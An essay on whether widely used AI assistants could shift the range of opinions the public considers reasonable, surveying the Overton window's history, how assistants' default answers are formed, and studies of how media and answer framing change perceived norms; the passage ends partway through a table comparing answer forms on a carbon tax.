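# Could widely used AI assistants shift which opinions the public considers reasonable?

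## What it means for an opinion to count as reasonable, and where AI assistants come in

The Overton window is the range of positions on a public question that a society considers acceptable at a given time. The term comes from American think-tank politics, where it meant the policies a politician could support without losing votes, but people now apply it to opinion in general. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. More than a billion people use them. An assistant's reply to a question about immigration or abortion contains facts and arguments, but it also gives the reader an idea of how accepted each opinion is, because it may present one view as established and another as disputed, or attach a warning to it. Newspapers and television have always done something similar. Whether assistants could also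 move the window depends on what the window is, where their answers come from, and several claims about people that researchers can test separately.

### Overton's idea and its later versions

Joseph P. Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), he developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to potential donors how an organisation that doesn't run in elections or vote on legislation could still influence policy. He proposed arranging the possible policies on any issue by how much the government interferes. He drew this scale vertically, with the most freedom at the top, so that nobody would confuse it with the left-right spectrum. At any moment, only a group of neighbouring policies, the window, is politically possible. In his view, a think tank that wanted a policy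 outside the window should therefore try to change public opinion, and legislators would follow.

Overton died in a plane crash in 2003. His colleague Joseph Lehman, later the Center's president, built a presentation around the idea, and their colleagues named it after Overton. Lehman (2009) argued that a few politicians can move the window, but most "react to it and validate it." In his account, social change comes first, then political change, then policy. He cited Prohibition as a policy whose social movement proved too weak to sustain it.

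The best-known part of the idea today is a ladder of six steps, on which a proposal climbs from unthinkable to radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and finally policy. Joshua Treviño, a conservative writer, added the ladder later, in a 2006 blog post that a contributor to the left-wing site Daily Kos reprinted at length. The ladder is useful because it makes acceptability a matter of degree, but it also puts on one scale things that need not occur together. "Popular" describes how many people agree, "acceptable" describes what they will tolerate, and "policy" describes the law, which may be neither popular nor acceptable.

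The Daily Kos contributor concluded from Treviño that advocates should say something extreme and take the criticism, because ideas that used to sound radical will then sound moderate by comparison. Many people now understand the window this way. *The myth of the Overton Window*, an essay in the politics newsletter Slow Boring, calls this a "mutant strain" with no evidence behind it, since Overton's own theory was that advocates move the window by persuading people that an idea is good. The essay accepts that comparison effects occur, as when Joe Biden's 2020 health plan seemed moderate after Bernie Sanders had campaigned for something larger. But it rejects the belief that any extreme claim will have this effect, because a bad one can provoke a backlash against similar ideas.

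### Acceptable to whom, and measured how

The Overton window originally described the positions politicians could support without risking defeat by voters, and the Mackinac Center still defines it that way. Ordinary people are judged by others, such as an employer or a congregation, and a remark that has no consequences in one setting may end a friendship in another. Even politicians may not share a single national window. One reader of the Slow Boring essay, citing the writer David French, commented that the two American parties now have separate windows that do not overlap at all on many topics.

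The concept is weaker on measurement. Russell (2006), the Center's first article on the subject for a general audience, compares the range of policies to a yardstick standing on end, but gives no units and no procedure for finding the window's edges. In practice, observers tend to infer the window from what politicians are willing to propose, then use it to explain that same willingness. The order of the policies is also open to dispute. Treviño's scale for education ran from "total freedom", meaning no government involvement, to total state control, and the Daily Kos contributor, himself a homeschooler, replied that a child with no public school to go to is hardly free. Lehman has since called the window an "imperfect but helpful" way to look at persuasion, which seems fair.

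A more usable definition treats the range of acceptable opinion as the set of positions on a question that people in a society think someone can hold in public without losing standing. Survey researchers can at least ask people about this. They still have to decide whose judgement counts and how many people must find a position tolerable for it to fall within the range. A cut-off at half the population may produce a different range from a cut-off at a quarter.

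### What she thinks, what she thinks others think, and what she thinks they will stand for

Suppose a dairy farmer favours a tax on methane from cattle. That is her personal attitude. She guesses that about one farmer in twenty in her district agrees with her. Social scientists call this a descriptive norm, meaning a belief about how many others hold a position. She also expects that her neighbours would stop lending her machinery if she spoke up at the cooperative's annual meeting. Her belief about whether others approve of holding or voicing the position is an injunctive norm.

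Each of these can change without the others. If she reads a survey in which a third of farmers support the tax, her estimate of support will rise, but her own opinion won't have changed, and she may still expect trouble from the other two thirds. If the cooperative's new chairman announces that he wants to hear every side of the methane question, speaking will look safer even though nobody has changed their mind about the tax. An opinion can also be rare but safe to express. Hardly anyone wants to abolish the penny within a week, but nobody would lose a friend for saying they did.

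Formal models also distinguish private opinion from perceived opinion. In *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (2024), each person has a private opinion between 0 (complete opposition) and 1 (complete support), and a separate "descriptive belief" that includes an estimate of the share of the population that approves. Because speaking carries a penalty in the model, what people say in public can differ from what they privately think.

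The range of acceptable opinion is mostly a matter of injunctive norms aggregated across a population. Polls of what voters favour do not measure this range, and neither do experiments that record only whether people changed their minds.

### Narrowing, widening and shift

The range narrows when fewer positions count as acceptable and widens when more do. It shifts when it moves to one side without changing width. Overton's favourite illustration, school choice in Michigan, shows how the edges can move separately. In the 1980s, by Russell's account, a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Over the following years charter schools became safe to support, which alone would have widened the range. But the bottom edge rose too, as restricting home schooling became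 a political risk, which it had not been for earlier politicians. Because both edges moved the same way, the change was at least partly a shift.

People's own opinions can change without changing which opinions they consider reasonable. Suppose a town's residents are asked for the right top rate of income tax, and their answers range from 20% to 70%. Ten years later, nearly all of them answer between 35% and 50%. Their views have become more moderate, but in both years they may say that a neighbour could defend any rate from 20% to 70% at dinner without embarrassment.

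*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart, 2026) describes a computer simulation with the same separation. It has a "hard" window, the fixed range of attitudes that a social media platform treats as acceptable, and a "soft" window, the range of views a person has encountered recently. The simulation penalizes attitudes outside either window. In the main runs, 100 simulated people post about two topics. Each person remembers recent posts and treats people whose views are closer than average to their own as allies. They then try small random changes of attitude and tend to keep those that move them closer to their allies and further from everyone else, without taking them too far from what they said before.

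The hard window kept the same width throughout each run. Some populations converged on a broad consensus, so attitudes moderated without the window narrowing. Others split into two camps within the window, and some of these then broke out of it. A tighter window did not reliably produce moderation. Intermediate widths favoured consensus, while narrow ones tended to end in runaway polarization. Klingborg and colleagues set the width themselves, so their simulation cannot show whether real standards of acceptability would stay fixed while attitudes converged. But the results make it hard to treat the width of the window and the spread of attitudes as one quantity.

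### Where an assistant's default answer comes from

A default answer is what an assistant gives a user who has not asked for any particular viewpoint. The assistant generates it with a language model rather than using text an editor wrote in advance. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Engineers build it by running it over an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. After this stage, the model can continue a party manifesto or a sermon about equally well. But it more readily produces positions that appear often in the collection, or in the kind of writing associated with the question, than positions that hardly appear. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), who applied Overton's idea to language models in *POW*, write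 that the models "inherently reflect the biases present in their training data".

Post-training then turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. People write examples of good replies or mark the better of two replies, and companies also use other models to grade replies against written principles. Further training makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. At this stage a company determines, deliberately or through its graders' combined preferences, whether a question about abortion will usually get a verdict, a list of arguments or a polite refusal. Post-training can also have a substantial effect on a model's politics. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi cite work by David Rozado, who shifted the political leanings of models by training them further on politically aligned text.

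The company can also steer the finished model with written instructions, which its software places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. These may include an instruction not to give opinions on contested subjects. Changing them requires no new training, so a company can change how its assistant behaves for every user in an afternoon. Many assistants also search the web. The software adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, so the answer depends partly on which pages the search ranked highly that day.

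Two people who type the same question may get different replies, because the model usually picks its words with some randomness and some assistants keep notes on a user's earlier conversations. Small changes in phrasing also affect the reply. A user can ask for the best case for a position that the assistant would never volunteer. The positions a model will argue for on request make up its expressible range. That range may be broad while the default leans one way, and a user who never asks for anything else will see only the default.

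### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users, but far fewer people go to an assistant for news. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report, an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Among people under 35, the share is about one in six, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Press Gazette (2026) notes that weekly use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

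Figures for politics are patchier. In Britain, as many as 13% of eligible voters, and 32% of chatbot users, sought political information relevant to their vote from a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election, according to an estimate in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In the United States, about half of adults reported using chatbots in a Pew Research Center survey, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

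These numbers do not measure how much people are exposed to an assistant's view of what is reasonable. Someone who asks one question about a football transfer may count as a weekly news user, but a student who has an assistant draft an essay on colonialism, or a resident who has it draft a letter to the council about a new mosque, probably would not. Yet those drafts may contain many judgements about which arguments are acceptable.

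### The argument in five premises

The case that assistants could change the range of acceptable opinion runs as follows.

1. Media change perceived norms. What people read, hear and watch affects their beliefs about which opinions others hold and which they will tolerate.
2. Assistants rank opinions in similar ways for many users. Their default answers present some positions as settled, some as open and some as beyond the pale, and the ranking varies little from one user to the next.
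3. Exposure changes users. People who receive such answers come away with different attitudes, or with different beliefs about what others think and accept.
4. The changes add up. Across millions of users they point mostly in one direction and do not cancel out.
5. The result feeds back. What people then say and write affects later answers, through new training text, through the pages that web search finds, or through the choices of the companies.

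The media premise provides a precedent and a mechanism, but assistants might work differently from television, so the claim about their users needs its own evidence. If users don't change, or if their changes cancel out, the conclusion fails no matter how uniform the assistants' answers are. Changes in attitude alone would not establish the conclusion either, because the farmer may come to like the methane tax and still not dare to mention it. Feedback affects whether a small change could grow, but a single lasting change could happen without it.

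It is unclear from this argument whether AI assistants would narrow, widen or shift the range of opinions the public considers reasonable. Answers that omit minority positions, or mention them only with a warning, could narrow it. It could widen if an assistant calmly sets out the case for a view that its user had never heard a respectable person defend. A consistent lean to one political side could shift it.

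## How mass media change beliefs about what other people accept

The dairy farmer who favours a methane tax has heard some of her neighbours talk, but her impression of what everyone else thinks comes largely from newspapers, radio and television. If the coverage changes, her estimate of who agrees with her may change, as may her view of what she could say at the cooperative.

Mass media can change what a person believes others accept in at least three ways. They can show her how many people hold a view. They can spread the news so openly that she knows her neighbours have heard it too. They can also give her a reason that other people will respect for holding her opinion.

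### Numbers, common knowledge and cover

Polls and election results can show people how common an opinion is, but more often people have to infer it. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck distinguish three sources of such estimates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*: the behaviour of people one can observe, summary figures about a group, and the decisions of institutions. News organisations report all three. New information matters most where people have misjudged each other's views, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation, according to Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin's *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Such errors can last because people who feel outnumbered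 tend to keep quiet (the "spiral of silence").

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the cooperative sends each member a letter reporting that a third of local farmers support the methane tax. The farmer now knows the figure, but she can't tell whether the man who lends her his baler read his letter, and he may still treat her as a lone eccentric. If the chairman instead reads the figure aloud at the annual meeting, she sees everyone hear it. The man with the baler may dislike the tax as much as ever, but he now knows that a third of the room would take her side and that she knows this too.

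Reasons work differently, because they can change what listeners infer about a person who voices an opinion. A man who objects to a new hostel for asylum seekers may dislike foreigners, or he may have read that the building has no fire escape. If his neighbours can't tell which, they have weaker grounds for condemning him. A newspaper report about the missing fire escape could therefore free people to say what they already thought, even if it persuaded nobody. Economists call such a reason a rationale, and the protection it gives "social cover".

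### Two interviews on Sky News

*Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views* (Bolet and Foos, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a broadcast changes beliefs about other people's opinions. The study used two real interviews that Sky News broadcast in 2018. In the Australian interview, Blair Cottrell, former leader of the United Patriots Front, argued against admitting immigrants from cultures too unlike Australia's, blamed crime on "African gangs" and promoted his men-only club. The interviewer did not challenge him. Sky withdrew the interview within hours and later apologised. In the British interview, Tommy Robinson, co-founder of the English Defence League, praised a temporary halt to mosque building and called for a travel ban on refugees from "failed states". His interviewer objected that a halt to mosque building would violate freedom of worship, and asked for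 his sources.

The polling firm Survation recruited nationally representative samples of 5,062 adults in Australia and 5,482 in Britain. Each person listened to a recording of one and a half to two and a half minutes, which they could not skip. Some heard the interview with the activist, while the control group heard a weather report. In Australia the interview was the uncritical original. In Britain, Bolet and Foos made two versions from the same Robinson segments, one with the journalist's challenges and one without. They also varied the stated source by having a presenter announce at the start and end of each clip that it came from either Sky News or the presenter's own YouTube channel.

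Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the activist's statements, estimated what percentage of their compatriots agreed with each one, and judged how respectable he was. The table shows how responses differed from those in the weather report condition, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Recording | Listeners' own agreement | Their estimate of how many others agree |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, unchallenged interview | up 3 to 4 points | up 2 to 3 points |
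| Britain, unchallenged interview | up 3 to 4 points | up 6 points |
| Britain, challenged interview | no change | up 2 points |

These effects are small to medium, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they followed a clip that lasted a few minutes at most. Listeners also knew whom they were hearing. In Britain, those who heard Robinson were nearly 60 percentage points more likely than the control group to identify him as far right, and the journalist's challenges added almost nothing to that recognition. People with liberal social attitudes did not move away from the activist's position. The effect on agreement looked somewhat weaker among them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

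British listeners who heard the challenged interview agreed with Robinson no more than the control group did, but they still thought more of their compatriots shared his views. Bolet and Foos did not isolate the cause, but the content of the challenges probably explains part of it. The journalist disputed whether Robinson's claims were true and whether his proposals respected religious freedom, but he did not dispute that many people agreed with Robinson. His persistence may even have suggested that they did, since national broadcasters seldom argue with someone who has no following. Bolet and Foos similarly suggest that airtime makes a marginal activist look like the spokesman for a large constituency.

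People also tend to assume that others think as they do. This could explain some of the six-point rise after the uncritical interview, because listeners' own agreement rose too, but not the two-point rise, where their agreement hadn't risen. The two-point rise deserves less confidence, though, because it is statistically significant only at the 5% level, while the effects of the unchallenged interviews are significant at far stricter levels.

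The stated source made almost no difference to agreement or to estimates of public support. Bolet and Foos had expected Sky News to lend the activists credibility, and participants did rate it as more mainstream and trustworthy than the YouTube channel. Bolet and Foos favour the explanation that people respond to what they hear and give little thought to where it came from. They cite other experiments in which unfamiliar news sources changed opinion as much as familiar ones. But they concede that their cue was weak, since a presenter mentioned the source at the start and end of the clip. Both versions contained the same interview with the same professional interviewer. Because a YouTube channel also has a public audience, the experiment compared two kinds of broadcast, rather than a broadcast with something that only one person would hear.

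The question about respectability comes closer to measuring loss of standing, and the results differed between the countries. Few Australians in the control group had an opinion of Cottrell. Among those who heard his interview, about half called him respectable and about a third did not. Robinson was already notorious in Britain. The share who considered him unrespectable rose from about 45% in the control group to 60% after the unchallenged interview and to more than 67% after the challenged one. British listeners therefore thought worse of Robinson, even though they also thought more people shared his views. In the University of Essex's *Platforming right-wing views helps normalise them* (2025), Bolet said that unchallenged interviews shift what people regard as acceptable, but the experiment measured how many people listeners thought agreed with the views, not whether they considered the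 views acceptable.

For ethical reasons, Bolet and Foos told participants about the false claims as soon as they had answered, and so could not find out whether the effects lasted. They estimate that the Cottrell broadcast, with about 50,000 viewers, might have shifted the personal opinions of around 2,000 people. This estimate is doubtful because an average rise of four points on a scale of agreement could mean that one person in twenty-five changed sides, or equally that nearly everyone moved slightly towards agreement.

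David Broockman and Joshua Kalla came closer to ordinary viewing in a field experiment, *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes*. They paid regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN instead. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered little, and some of their political attitudes moderated. Much of the influence seems to come from the choice of what to report. But the main results concern the viewers' own knowledge and attitudes, and do not establish that they changed their beliefs about what other people accept.

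### Two Supreme Court rulings and the reaction to them

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people from March until four weeks after the decision. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) describes a significant increase, just after the ruling, in participants' belief that Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing. The increase was still present weeks later, and it occurred regardless of participants' politics. Their own attitudes to same-sex marriage did not change.

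Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment with 1,673 people. Some read an invented expert forecast that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read that it probably wouldn't. Those who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support. In the experiment, their own attitudes also became more favourable, as the Association for Psychological Science notes, though accounts of the research often leave this out. The survey followed a real event but had no control group of people who missed the news. The experiment had a proper comparison, but it measured people's views straight after they had read a few sentences. Together, the two studies support the claim that people's estimates of others' opinions change more readily than their own opinions do, but not the stronger claim that their own opinions don't change.

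It is also unclear what the survey participants were responding to. They may have thought the Court was a good judge of where the country was heading. But the ruling also set off celebrations across the country, and the White House was lit in rainbow colours. News coverage of either could have raised the estimates.

The Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, helped to separate these explanations because this time the loudest public reaction opposed the ruling. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans after a draft opinion leaked in May and again after the official ruling in June. One set of surveys returned to the same people, and the other drew new national samples of about 5,000. Although the Court had restricted abortion, perceived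 public support for legal abortion rose between May and June, by 2.4 points in the first set and 2.0 in the second.

Clark and colleagues attribute this to coverage of opposition to the ruling. Of the 21 opinion polls they identified from the period, 20 found strong support for abortion rights, and news coverage cited only those 20. Immediately after the ruling, about four million posts on Twitter engaged with such polls. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an essay by members of the same research group, concludes that people may learn more about norms from the reaction to a decision than from the decision itself.

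That seems the most likely reading, but the evidence that media played a role is circumstantial. People who had learned of the leak on social media perceived more public support for abortion than other people did, but they were also more supportive themselves, so the two groups may have differed before the leak. Clark and colleagues also asked how morally opposed to abortion other Americans were, which is closer to asking what people find acceptable, and found no significant change.

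Over longer periods, a change in what people think others believe may also change their own opinions. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research by the psychologist Eric Hehman and colleagues in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own same-sex marriage legislation. This is consistent with such an effect, though states that legislate early could also differ from the rest in other ways.

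### What an election result did to public behaviour

When people change their minds about what others believe, it matters for public debate only if they act on it. In 2018, Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether they do, with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area, but Hillary Clinton had won the county at its centre. Half the participants read the first fact and half read the second, among other items of local history.

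Each participant could then earn an extra dollar by authorising the researchers to donate to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants much less immigration. To make the group's views clear, the researchers quoted its founder's view that European-American culture needs a European-American majority. Participants paid nothing towards the donation, so refusing it lost them a dollar. Half the participants read that a website for local respondents would show only overall percentages, while the other half read that it would include their individual decisions, in wording that suggested their names might appear.

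Among those who read that Clinton had won, 30% authorised the donation in private but only 20% did so in public. Among those who read that Trump had won, 31% did so in private and 33% in public. The news about Trump removed the reluctance to donate publicly. It had no visible effect on private donations, so it probably didn't change what people thought of immigrants. On average, the Clinton group estimated that 42.6% of Pittsburgh voters agreed with two anti-immigrant statements, while the Trump group estimated 50.1%.

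The researchers explain the result with a simple model. Let *V* be what a person gains from an action he privately prefers, *P* the share of the audience he believes to be on his side, and *M* the weight he puts on approval. If a share *P* of the audience approves and 1 − *P* disapproves, then disapproval outweighs approval by (1 − *P*) − *P*, or 1 − 2*P*. He holds back in public when

*V* < *M*(1 − 2*P*).

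With *P* at 42.6%, the bracket is about 0.15, so someone who cares enough about approval will give up the dollar. At 50.1% it is practically zero and the pressure disappears. These figures illustrate the formula more than they test it, because the percentages are averages over all participants, who gave their estimates after deciding on the donation and may have adjusted them to fit. But they show why a modest change in perceived support can greatly change behaviour when opinion seems evenly split. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of perceived popularity raised public donations by 2.3 points.

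The comparison alone can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in the weeks around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's victory removed one. Before the vote, people who hadn't been told about his growing popularity were less willing to donate when someone would see it than when they could donate privately. After he won, that difference disappeared.

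A second experiment examined how people judge donors to the anti-immigration group. Each of 1,830 self-identified Democrats split two dollars with one such donor. They gave significantly more to donors who had acted publicly in an area Trump had won than to those who had acted privately or in an area Clinton had won. The amounts differed little among these other conditions.

This is some of the best evidence that a view's popularity reduces the punishment for expressing it. A man who donates in front of neighbours he believes to be xenophobic may only be going along with them, so his donation is weaker evidence of his character. That explains why the Democrats punished him less, even though they had not come to find xenophobia more acceptable. People can thus face less punishment for expressing a view while those who hear it dislike it as much as before.

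### Hearing it together, and having a reason

In the Pittsburgh experiment, participants could reasonably assume that their neighbours also knew who had won the election. The political scientist Eric Arias tried to separate the effect of a message from the effect of knowing that others have heard it, using a radio soap opera against domestic violence in an indigenous community in Mexico. Some residents listened to the programme privately, while others heard it in ways that made clear the community was listening too. Public listening increased people's rejection of violence against women, while private listening had no detectable effect on attitudes or perceived norms. If the programme had worked by argument alone, the private listeners should have changed as well.

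One community and one programme can't establish a general rule, and Bolet and Foos's listeners did change after hearing an interview on their own. The subject may matter, because a villager who privately comes to disapprove of wife-beating gains little by acting on it unless others will back her, whereas people can revise their estimate of how many Britons dislike mosques without anyone else's cooperation.

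Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and other economists studied rationales in *Justifying Dissent* (2023). They recruited American liberals who opposed the movement to defund the police, a position that could make them look racist to other liberals. All of them saw an article that gave evidence for their position, so any persuasion was the same for everyone. The researchers varied only the tweet that participants could post, which implied that they had read the evidence either before or after they came to oppose the movement. Participants were more willing to post the "before" version. Other liberals who saw that version thought its author was less prejudiced and punished the author less. The economists found the same pattern among conservatives who expressed anti-immigrant views.

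The audience in this experiment reasoned much as the Democrats did about the donor in a Trump-voting area. Both groups were less inclined to infer prejudice when the behaviour had another possible explanation, which was conformity in the donor's case and evidence in this one. A newspaper or television channel can supply such an explanation without changing anybody's mind or reporting how many others agree.

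### More common need not mean more acceptable

Most of these researchers measured beliefs about how many people hold a view. Selvanathan, Leidner and colleagues (2025), in *Far-right movements in the Western world*, asked about acceptability separately, and their results are the main evidence against a simple version of the media premise. In 2019 they surveyed 2,576 undergraduates in 15 Western countries about a far-right group in each, such as Alternative for Germany or Golden Dawn in Greece. On scales from 1 to 9, the students rated how often they had come across news of the group in the past month, how prevalent it was, and how acceptable they thought most of their fellow citizens found it.

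In all 15 countries, students who had seen more coverage thought the group was more prevalent, but in only five did they also think it was more acceptable to others. Pooled across countries, perceived prevalence was 0.28 points higher and perceived acceptability 0.06 points higher for each additional point of exposure. From the bottom to the top of the exposure scale, the difference is more than two points for prevalence and about half a point for acceptability. The abstract's statement that coverage was not consistently related to acceptability is fair, but the pooled link is statistically significant.

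People who thought the far right was more widespread were also more hostile towards it and felt more threatened by it. Selvanathan and colleagues call this a threat response and conclude that coverage does not inevitably normalise a movement. For example, a student who sees a neo-fascist march on the news every week may decide that fascists are widespread and that the country must stop them.

This evidence is limited. The students leaned left, and the survey excluded ethnic minorities and members of the far-right groups. All the measures came from one questionnaire, so people who already feared the far right may have noticed and remembered more coverage of it. The questions were also about organisations, and someone may despise a party but find one of its policies respectable. Selvanathan and colleagues cite an Italian study that does connect media use with perceived approval. In that study,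 people who used more right-wing media believed less strongly in a norm against discrimination and were more prejudiced against immigrants.

There is good evidence, from experiments and real events in several countries, that mass media change people's estimates of how many others hold a view. The evidence that media change beliefs about what others will tolerate is thinner and more mixed. Bursztyn and colleagues show how the first change can lead to the second, because people who think they have more allies expect less punishment. But this may not happen where a growing minority frightens the majority. A supporter of a despised party who hears that its support has doubled may reasonably expect both more allies and angrier opponents.

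### In a private conversation with an assistant

A user who asks an assistant about immigration is usually alone, but the answer could still change the user's estimate of public opinion. Bolet and Foos's participants and the people in Pittsburgh answered surveys online, with no audience present, and their estimates still changed. However, they had heard or read about something public, either a broadcast or an election. When an assistant says that "many people" hold a view, it doesn't point to any such event unless it cites a poll or a vote, so the user has to decide whether the remark describes the public or is just how the assistant talks.

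If the user does believe what an assistant tells him about other people's opinions, that private information may be enough to change what he says. Bursztyn and colleagues assume in their model that speaker and audience have both heard the election result, but they show that the main predictions hold even if only the speaker has. Someone who learns on his phone that half his town agrees with him has reason to expect a friendlier reception, whether or not the town has read the same thing. But an assistant that informs only the speaker does not make his audience more lenient. The Democrats were generous to the donor because they knew which candidate his area had chosen.

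The effect of supplying rationales probably carries over best from mass media to AI assistants. A newspaper prints the reasons its editors choose, whereas an assistant can produce a reason for almost any position, fitted to the user's situation, when they want to write to the council or reply to a cousin. But a reason protects the speaker from disapproval only if the audience hears it and believes it persuaded the speaker. Readers of a tweet might respect a criminologist's article more than an argument they suspect a chatbot wrote on request, though none of the experiments here tested this.

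Listeners could take Robinson's presence on Sky News as a sign that he had followers, because broadcasters ration their airtime. An assistant, by contrast, will discuss an obscure sect as readily as a governing party if the user asks, so its discussing a view is little evidence of how many people hold it. But an assistant might also bring up an opinion unprompted in order to rebut it, and the user might then remember, as Robinson's British listeners apparently did, that the opinion was common enough to need rebutting.

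The most obvious difference between mass media and a private conversation with an AI assistant is that the conversation doesn't create common knowledge. A million people may get much the same answer on the same day without any of them knowing that the others did. Users may come to assume that everybody consults the same few assistants and gets similar replies, and some share those replies with friends, which would restore part of the effect. But replies still vary from one user to the next. A farmer who asks about a methane tax could learn that a third of her district supports it, but she would not learn whether her neighbor had asked.

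## How the form of an answer marks an opinion as settled, disputed or unacceptable

An assistant will discuss almost any opinion on request, so users may judge an opinion's standing more by how the assistant answers than by whether it answers. A parent who reads "Vaccines do not cause autism" gets a different impression from one who reads "There are different views on whether vaccines cause autism", even if the same evidence follows. Journalists faced this choice long before AI companies did, and much of the evidence on its effects comes from research on news.

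### How journalists sort opinions

In a 1986 book on American coverage of the Vietnam War, the journalism historian Daniel Hallin divided political discourse into three concentric spheres. The innermost is the sphere of consensus, where journalists assume that everyone agrees. For example, a reporter covering a lifeboat rescue does not look for someone who opposed it. The next is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which contains the standard political debates, and journalists are expected to cover these neutrally. The outermost is the sphere of deviance, which contains opinions outside legitimate debate that journalists can ignore. The boundaries between the spheres move as public opinion changes.

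The spheres resemble the Overton window, but they describe how journalists behave rather than what the public will tolerate, which makes them easier to observe. A researcher can record from a newspaper's archive which claims reporters stated as fact, which they set against a rival claim and which they left out. The researcher can't tell from the archive whether readers accepted that classification.

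In his indexing hypothesis, published in 1990, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that journalists adjust the range of views in the news to the range debated among governing elites. For example, newspapers carry both cases when government and opposition disagree over a war, but when both support it, its critics may get little serious coverage, however many people share their view.

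An assistant can also state a view as fact, set it beside its rivals or decline to discuss it. A newspaper can leave out a deviant opinion without its readers noticing, but an assistant often encounters such an opinion because a user has asked about it. It has to reply, and a refusal is more noticeable than an omission. Assistants have no obvious equivalent of Bennett's elites. The closest is probably the published text that models learn from, since professional writers produce a disproportionate share of it.

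### One comment from each side

Critics of the press call coverage "false balance" when it treats a question as an open controversy even though nearly all the evidence or expert opinion is on one side. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether exact figures protect readers from being misled by such coverage.

In the experiment closest to political news, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics. A table showed what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some participants saw only the table. Others also saw a short comment from one economist on each side, with an explanation of how Koehler had picked them. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than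 policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two, including whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

People who read the paired comments saw less agreement among the economists on the near-unanimous statements, even though the percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the divisive statements.

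The effect was not statistically significant on one measure, which asked participants to predict how many of 20 additional economists would agree. Perhaps people remembered the number but no longer felt it amounted to a consensus.

Koehler found the same pattern when participants estimated a film's average review score from a table of critics' verdicts. For well-reviewed films, participants who saw only the table estimated about 90 out of 100, while those who also read one very good and one very bad review estimated between 84 and 88. A pair of middling reviews did not have this effect, so the conflict between the reviews seems to matter more than their presence. The difference was largest when participants had to rate each review. This suggests that paired comments could do more harm in ordinary reading, where people may pay more attention to the arguments than to a background statistic.

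Earlier findings are mostly similar. In several experiments that Koehler reviews, people who read a balanced newspaper article about the discredited link between vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement among experts than people who read a one-sided article. Results on other subjects were mixed. *Northwestern research finds 'bothsidesism' in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

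These experiments mainly concern what people believe about experts. Someone can think economists disagree about a carbon tax without expecting her neighbours to tolerate both opinions. Having an expert on her side might protect her from disapproval, but Koehler did not ask whether the opinions were acceptable.

### What an extreme proposal does to its neighbours

A reader's impression may also depend on which positions an answer includes. In six survey experiments on American politics, the political scientist Gabor Simonovits added a policy far outside the mainstream to the options participants considered. Participants then saw the mainstream policy on the same side as more centrist, and support for it rose. There was no sign that their own positions on the issue had changed.

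This result gives some support to the popular version of Overton's idea, but a survey is an easy test because no opponent can use the extreme proposal against the moderates. The result also shows only where people place the mainstream policy, not whether they came to regard the extreme one as respectable.

### Five answers about a carbon tax

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the government should tax carbon. The table gives five forms the answer could take, what a reader might infer from each, and whether experiments on people support the inference.

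| Form | Possible answer | What a reader may infer | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | Yes, because it is the cheapest way to cut emissions. | Informed people agree, and opposing the tax is simply a mistake. | Partly tested: one-sided articles led to more perceived expert agreement than balanced ones. That opponents would lose standing is only plausible. |
| Two equal sides | A paragraph for the tax and one of the same length against it. | Experts are divided, and both positions are respectable. | Partly tested: Koehler found lower perceived agreement on near-unanimous questions. The effect on respectability is only plausible. |
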